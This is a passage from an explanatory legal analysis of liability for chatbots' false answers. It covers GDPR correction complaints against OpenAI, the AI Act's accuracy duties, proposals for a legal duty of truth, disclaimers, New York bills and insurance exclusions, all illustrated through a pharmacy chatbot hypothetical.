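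The task force was right not to let the company's stated purpose decide the matter. Otherwise, any developer could avoid the principle by declaring that its chatbot produces text rather than facts. The argument would be even weaker for the pharmacy, which put a chatbot on its website to inform customers.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The privacy campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about false answers. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's birth date. Fortune (2024) identified the unnamed complainant as Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb. According to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date on the grounds that this was impossible.

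Noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* argues that errors may be tolerable when a student uses ChatGPT for homework, but not when they concern individuals. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher in Poland, had made a similar complaint in August 2023 after ChatGPT wrote an inaccurate biography of him. CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI refused to correct that biography too.

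The second noyb complaint, filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, concerns a much more damaging falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer got his hometown and number of sons right, and the age gap between the sons was close to the real one, according to the complaint (noyb, 2025).

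Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation, because he had asked the question himself and the complaint names no other reader. He feared that the answer might leak or that ChatGPT might repeat it to people in his town, but under the GDPR he did not have to prove that anyone else had seen it.

Holmen had complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to fine the company. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). In the complaint, noyb accepts that newer versions, which search the web, are less likely to repeat the story, but notes that the original conversation still exists.

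The complaint also quotes OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. This goes too far, because the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. A better argument is that OpenAI knew about a specific false accusation and sent a standard reply. The outcome could then depend on what OpenAI could reasonably have done about the accusation.

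No EU authority appears to have answered that question yet. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Norwegian complaint named only OpenAI's American company and described the Irish office as a sales operation, but the Irish commission still took over the case. It was pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page. The Austrian authority tried to mediate in the Schrems case before deciding that it was not a matter for Austria alone. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that an Irish complaints unit received the case in January 2025 and that it remained open that December.

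### Why a filter may not count as a correction

OpenAI told the Garante that, where possible, it responds to correction requests by training the model further to remove the error. If that does not work, it said, it stops the person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. According to the German news site heise, OpenAI said in Schrems's case that it could block answers by name, but only by filtering out everything about him.

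Schrems wanted the chatbot to give his correct date of birth or none, but he would have got a chatbot that refused to discuss him at all. A correction replaces a false statement with a true one, so refusing to answer looks more like erasure than correction. When the person is a public figure, the refusal also deprives the public of accurate information, as happened when Baidu's chatbot stopped answering questions about the lawyer Li Xiaoliang.

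Even if a filter counts as erasure, it may be incomplete because it leaves the model unchanged. The false claim could reappear in different words, or in another company's product that uses the same model without the filter. In some ways a filter resembles the GDPR's separate right to restrict processing, under which a controller keeps data but largely stops using it, for instance while it checks whether the data is accurate.

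The strongest argument for filters comes from search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked pages stay online. A developer could argue that a filter on a name does the same. The comparison is weaker if the developer's own model invented the accusation, because the search engine did not write the pages it linked to.

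The dispute is largely about whether the model contains the data. If it does, a filter that blocks the false answer only hides the data. Otherwise, the false answer exists only when the chatbot generates it, and a filter that reliably prevents this leaves nothing that the law covers.

Deleting training data would not necessarily help. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how OpenAI settled a Dutch complaint about access to personal data. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people, so it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but could not find every passage about someone. It had not found the complainant's email address, and it promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

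That may satisfy someone who wants privacy, but it is a poor remedy for an invented claim, which may not have been in the training data. Removing accurate information could make matters worse, because a model that had learned less about Schrems would be more likely to get his birthday wrong unless it had also learned to decline to answer.

In April 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to provide a tool for correcting inaccurate output, or for erasing the data if correction was technically impossible. This is a practical compromise, but it makes the remedy depend on the state of the technology. A chatbot that can consult a reliable page before answering a question about someone can often give the right date, so a claim that correction is impossible should be harder to accept now than in 2023.

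### The Italian fine and the open accuracy charge

The Italian authority came closest to a ruling. On 30 March 2023, it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, partly because some answers about people were false, and it later charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI replied that it warned users, that it was working to improve its models, and that they had a lower hallucination rate than its main competitors' models in a November 2023 study.

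In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros for breaches such as failing to inform people about the use of their data and to check users' ages, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the accuracy principle. It considered the accuracy issue "far from resolved" and classified the alleged breach as continuing. Because OpenAI had acquired a recognized establishment in Ireland on 15 February 2024, the Garante concluded that it could no longer decide this charge and referred it to the Irish data protection authority.

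On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision. It held that once Ireland became the lead authority, the Italian authority should have transferred every charge it had not finally decided, including those about breaches that had already ended. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish commission to take up the remaining allegations.

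*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis of the judgment, however, doubts that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it doesn't, nobody could punish that conduct. The accuracy charge should not be affected, because a breach that was still going on in February 2024 is Ireland's responsibility on either view. Treating inaccuracy as a continuing breach therefore meant that Italy could not decide the charge, but Ireland still can.

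### Accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general 2024 AI law, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and some systems in products that already need safety checks. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must include the provider's (usually the developer's) declaration of that level and how it was measured. Under Article 13, they must also include the accuracy deployers can expect and any known circumstances that may reduce it.

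Suppose an employer uses a high-risk chatbot to summarize job applications, and its developer declares that 98% of its statements about applicants are correct. If 1,000 of its 50,000 statements are false, the system has performed as declared. If 98% is appropriate for recruitment, the developer has not breached Article 15 of the AI Act. But each false statement is also personal data about an applicant, who can demand a correction under the GDPR. Conversely, if the system's accuracy falls to 90%, the developer may be in breach of Article 15 even when a particular applicant's summary is entirely correct.

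Like the Texas settlement with Pieces, the Act makes companies say what they measure. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no number, so technical standards and regulators will have to decide what is appropriate for each use.

Most chatbots are not high-risk. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about refunds is not on the list, and neither is a general-purpose chatbot as such. The pharmacy's chatbot might be high-risk if its maker intends it to guide patients' treatment, since it could then count as a medical device.

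For ordinary chatbots, the main rule is Article 50, which requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A provider that labels its chatbot "your AI assistant" complies with this rule even if the chatbot then describes a refund policy that does not exist. Providers must also mark generated text so that software can detect it, but the mark does not show whether the text is true.

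Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model, and to tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health or safety. Neither article makes a developer responsible for an individual false answer. But if the pharmacy's supplier had documented that its model often approved dangerous drug combinations, that record could help Ana prove negligence.

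Many of these duties do not apply yet. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to change the Act. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
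|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Accuracy and instructions, sensitive uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Accuracy and instructions, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 of the AI Act does not bind any company until December 2027. The GDPR's accuracy principle already applies, but only to statements about people. If a chatbot invents a campus, a refund policy or a court case, neither law currently requires the answer to be true.

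### Should there be a legal duty to tell the truth?

Three researchers then at the University of Oxford, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, want to fill this gap. Their 2024 article *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models produce confident, plausible answers that contain errors, misleading references and biased information. The article calls this "careless speech".
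2. Each instance may be too small to sue over, but together they can gradually damage science, education and public debate.
3. EU law imposes duties of truth only in particular sectors, so it does not prevent this damage.
4. Scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians have such duties because society relies on them for knowledge, and it now relies on language models in a similar way.
5. Courts can hold a company responsible for words that its software generated, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2013 over Google's autocomplete.
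6. The law should therefore require developers to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

The third premise is largely right, as the AI Act shows. The second is a plausible prediction, but it is hard to test because we would need to know what people would have believed without chatbots. The comparison with librarians supports a more modest duty than the article proposes. A librarian has to choose and catalogue books carefully but does not vouch for every sentence in them. The autocomplete ruling is also weaker support than it seems, because Google had to act only once it knew of a violation, whereas the proposed duty would apply before anyone complains.

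A law can impose a duty to reduce errors, as China's rules already do, even if nobody can build a general-purpose model that is always right. That common objection would rule out only a duty to guarantee that every answer is correct.

Contested facts are a more serious problem. Anyone can check whether a court case exists, but economists disagree about how much a minimum wage affects employment. A developer could comply by having its model describe the disagreement, though somebody would still have to decide which views to include. The law could avoid this problem by covering only facts that are easy to check. But it would then miss much of what worries Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, because a one-sided answer can mislead people without containing a false statement.

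A regulator that enforces a duty of truth has to decide what is true, and a government could use this power against its critics. The "open, democratic processes" are meant to keep both officials and companies from making that decision. But a majority can be wrong, and it is unclear how these processes would work for the millions of subjects that people ask about.

Rules about methods would be safer than rules about content. A regulator could require developers to check that cited sources exist, show where a claim came from and publish error rates by subject. It would then never have to decide which claims are true on disputed topics such as the minimum wage. Such a duty would closely resemble Article 15 of the AI Act, extended from high-risk systems to ordinary chatbots.

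### Dr Berg's request

Dr Berg's case in part (c) is simpler than one based on a general duty of truth, because the false answer concerns an identifiable person and one letter from the medical regulator disproves it. Suppose the pharmacy operates only in Germany. It is very likely a controller, because it decided to answer customers' questions with a chatbot, and Dr Berg can write to it without a lawyer.

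The pharmacy may have kept a log of Ana's chat. Nobody disputes that such a log is stored data, so the pharmacy cannot avoid correcting or deleting it by arguing that models contain no facts. But Dr Berg should ask for a copy first, because the log could be the best evidence for a defamation claim. The GDPR also lets people ask a controller to restrict the use of unlawfully processed data instead of erasing it.

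To prevent a repetition, the pharmacy could stop its chatbot from discussing named doctors. Its customers would lose almost nothing, so the main objection to OpenAI's filter hardly applies here. Getting the developer to change the underlying model would be harder, for the same reasons that have delayed the Schrems and Holmen complaints.

If the pharmacy ignores the request, Dr Berg can complain to the German authority for free. The pharmacy has no establishment in another EU country, so the case should not have to go through Ireland. Dr Berg can also sue, and the label can change the result because it affects who has to prove fault. A German defamation claim for damages would require Dr Berg to prove carelessness. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in 2023, the controller has to prove that it was not at fault. Dr Berg would still have to prove some harm from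 the breach, which can be distress alone and need not be serious, but a court may award very little if Ana was the only person who read the accusation.

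## Warnings, contract terms and insurance

Courts choose a label such as negligence or defamation after a false answer has caused harm. Companies try to influence the outcome beforehand through on-screen notices, contract terms and insurance. These can matter a lot to Ana, the pharmacy and the developer, but much less to Dr Berg, who has not agreed to any terms.

### Warnings, exclusions and indemnities

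A warning informs users but does not take away anyone's right to sue. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, users acknowledge that they "should not rely on any Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". Such a warning can still help the company, because it makes relying on an unchecked answer less reasonable and because giving a warning is part of taking care.

Suppliers of professional tools give similar warnings. Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal database Westlaw, said in 2024 that its AI research tool can occasionally be inaccurate and that lawyers should use it alongside other research. Such a warning helps the supplier if a lawyer sues, and makes it harder for the lawyer to explain an unchecked citation to a judge.

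An exclusion clause removes or limits liability that a company would otherwise have. In its terms for users outside Europe, as quoted by the online terms archive ConductAtlas, OpenAI says that use of its output is "at your sole risk". In the same sentence, it warns users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information".

The law restricts exclusions of liability much more than warnings. In England, a business cannot exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. German law has a similar rule for standard terms, and manufacturers cannot contract out of liability under the EU's new product liability directive. An exclusion is more useful against purely financial losses, especially between businesses.

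Contract terms can matter even when they don't exclude any liability. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI services, points out that consumer protection laws rely on terms to establish the quality customers can expect. For example, a pharmacy that offers "general information" has promised less than one that offers "your personal pharmacist".

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. Suppose a court orders the pharmacy to pay Ana 12,000 euros. The developer has promised to indemnify the pharmacy, but only up to the 3,000 euros in fees that the pharmacy paid last year. Ana can still collect the full 12,000 euros from the pharmacy, which recovers 3,000 from the developer and bears the other 9,000.

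The best-known indemnities from AI developers cover copyright claims, not claims over a refund that a chatbot made up. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude beta features from any indemnity. A contract for US government customers of Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose and requires it to warn its own users that factual claims may be false. If a pharmacy signed similar terms and left out the warning, it would be in breach of contract and would find it harder to pass Ana's claim on to the developer.

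No warning, exclusion or indemnity can take away Dr Berg's claim. However, someone who is not a party to a contract can sometimes benefit from it. Under the English Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, the pharmacy's terms with Ana could also protect the developer if they named it, subject to the limits that apply to any exclusion.

### What notices did in court

Companies have relied on notices, or on arguments that serve the same purpose, in five of the main cases:

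| Case | What the company relied on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia (*Walters*) | Repeated warnings that output could be wrong | Helped show that a reader would not take the accusation as fact |
| Delaware (*Starbuck*) | Warnings that neither side had yet put in evidence | None so far |
| Munich | Links that let readers check the summary | None |
| Hamm | The claim that everyone knows AI makes mistakes | None |
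| Hangzhou | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat | Helped show reasonable care |

The companies in Georgia and Hangzhou won under rules that depended on how a reader would understand the answer or how careful the company had been, and a notice is relevant to both. In Munich and Hamm, the claimants wanted an order to stop false statements, and they did not have to prove that the company had been careless or that any particular person had relied on the answer. A notice doesn't make a false statement true or make it someone else's, and if anything, the wording "our AI can make mistakes" confirms that the AI is the company's.

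No company won because of its notice alone. The journalist in the Georgia case had other reasons to doubt ChatGPT, and Liang, in the Hangzhou case, had lost nothing. In the German cases, the clinic relied on what people supposedly know and Google relied on its links, so a company with a prominent warning beside each answer could still argue that its readers understood the answer differently.

### Do people heed warnings?

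Very few people read terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. A warning that appears only in a chatbot's terms will probably reach very few users.

On-screen warnings work better, at least in experiments. Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false. A warning helped them detect the false answers without clearly lowering their trust in the genuine ones. But the researchers had asked these participants to judge accuracy, whereas Ana was trying to find out whether she could take her tablets.

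The result was less encouraging when people had a task to complete. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw uncertain passages highlighted or advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. We should expect this of a general disclaimer, because it is the same for true and false answers.

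A warning about a particular answer gives the user more information than a general one. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This supports the Hangzhou court's demand for specific warnings where safety is at stake. Yet developers seem to be including fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. Fewer disclaimers might be reasonable if the answers have improved, but users still can't tell which answers are wrong.

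### New York's bills

New York came close to requiring an on-screen warning. Its legislature passed bill A3411 in March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output may be inaccurate, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for leaving it out.

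New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill requiring AI accuracy warnings on 20 November. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also cover art and fiction and might violate free-speech protections. ChatGPT already displays an accuracy warning, while Grok's is in its terms. Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes for a compromise next year.

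Vanel and his co-sponsor introduced the bill after Meta's AI falsely reported sexual harassment allegations against them and other state lawmakers. A notice might have made readers doubt the story. It would also have given Meta a better defence if the lawmakers had sued for defamation.

Another of Vanel's bills would limit the effect of companies' disclaimers about chatbots that stand in for a human representative. In its original version, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), a company with more than 20 employees "may not disclaim liability of any kind" if such a chatbot gives materially false information that harms a user. The company would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially cured the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. Under such a rule, Air Canada could have ended the dispute by promptly refunding Moffatt, but not just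 by promising to update its chatbot.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it creates a new liability or only preserves existing claims, although its official summary supports the view that it creates one. Vanel has since amended the bill. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) lists the Senate version as having been in committee since January 2026.

A third bill, S7263, would forbid chatbots to give substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give. Users could sue for their losses, and a notice that the chatbot is not human would be no defence, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. The bill covers companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not developers that only license the technology to them (Yolin 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional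 Advice*). Vanel's disclaimer bill has the same exception. Under either bill, a deployer would therefore have to recover its losses from the developer through their contract, if it can.

S7263 went to the Senate Rules Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The legislative session closes at the end of the year, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed.

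### How insurers classify a false answer

An insurance policy covers only certain kinds of loss, so an insurer also has to decide what kind of mistake a false answer is. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for companies that buy insurance, suggests which policies are likely to respond. Combined with the usual policy wording, it gives roughly this picture of Ana's case:

| Incident | Insurer's category | Policy most likely to pay | Likely dispute |
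|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Refund | Professional error | Errors and omissions | Is an answer about refunds a professional service? |
| (b) Hospital stay | Bodily injury, perhaps from a product | General or product liability | Does an exclusion for professional services apply? |
| (c) Dr Berg | Publication | Media liability, sometimes general liability | Did the pharmacy publish the accusation? |
| (d) Invented case | Professional error | Lawyer's malpractice insurance | Does the policy cover sanctions? |

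A pharmacy with only one of these policies could be insured against Ana's claim but not Dr Berg's. Insurers also commonly exclude intentional wrongdoing, so a claimant who proves deceit rather than negligence may win a larger award that the company's insurer refuses to pay.

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. Lawyers call the resulting cover "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers worry that one faulty system can produce thousands of similar claims at once. In January 2026, optional AI exclusions became available for the standard general liability forms on which most American insurers base their policies.

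Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if it arises out of generative AI. Another of the Office's forms removes bodily injury and property damage from separate product liability cover. The broadest form removes all three kinds of harm from a general liability policy. If the pharmacy's policy included that form, it would probably not cover (b) or (c).

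The forms define generative AI as a learning system "trained on data" that can create content or responses. A chatbot that only displays sentences written by employees would not meet this definition. The tribunal in *Moffatt* could decide the case without knowing how Air Canada's chatbot worked, but an insurer applying it would need to know.

The words "arising out of" may cause more trouble. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim. Similarly, a pharmacist who checks and prints a leaflet drafted by AI might lose cover for a mistake in it.

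It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. Despite its title, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites those filings. They show what insurers may use rather than what customers have bought. An executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some insurers may prefer to charge extra to cover the risk, because broad exclusions make a policy less attractive.

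Others sell separate cover. In April 2025, Chaucer (2025), an insurer at Lloyd's of London, announced a policy with the start-up Armilla that covers "hallucinations (false or misleading AI outputs)". Armilla (2025) described the trigger as underperformance, including hallucinations that lead to damages. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, explains that a single mistake would not trigger a payment. The chatbot must have performed worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by falling from 95% correct answers to 85%.

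Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a year. At 95% accuracy, it gives 2,500 wrong answers, and the pharmacy would have to pay any resulting claims itself. At 85%, it gives 7,500 wrong answers, and the policy could pay. The pharmacy might lose in court over one false answer and recover nothing from the policy because its chatbot was at least as accurate as expected. Armilla told the newspaper that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the airline's chatbot had been less accurate than expected.

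Newer insurance products use categories closer to the legal ones. According to FF News, a later Armilla policy has separate parts for financial loss from inaccuracies and for harmful output such as defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes planned cover from another start-up, Testudo, for misstatements, defamation and bodily injury. Testudo aimed it at companies that use other firms' AI, such as the pharmacy, and did not intend to insure developers at first.

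### The pharmacy's notice

The notice "AI can make mistakes" gives the pharmacy little protection in (a), because it gave Ana no particular reason to doubt an answer about the pharmacy's own refund policy.

In (b), the notice cannot exclude liability for an injury caused by negligence, though it might add to the argument that Ana was partly to blame. Telling her to ask a pharmacist before combining these tablets would be stronger evidence of care, especially if the chatbot did not also tell her that the combination was safe.

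In (c), the notice is useful only as evidence that Ana may not have believed the accusation. That could reduce the damages, but a German court could still prohibit repetition of the accusation.
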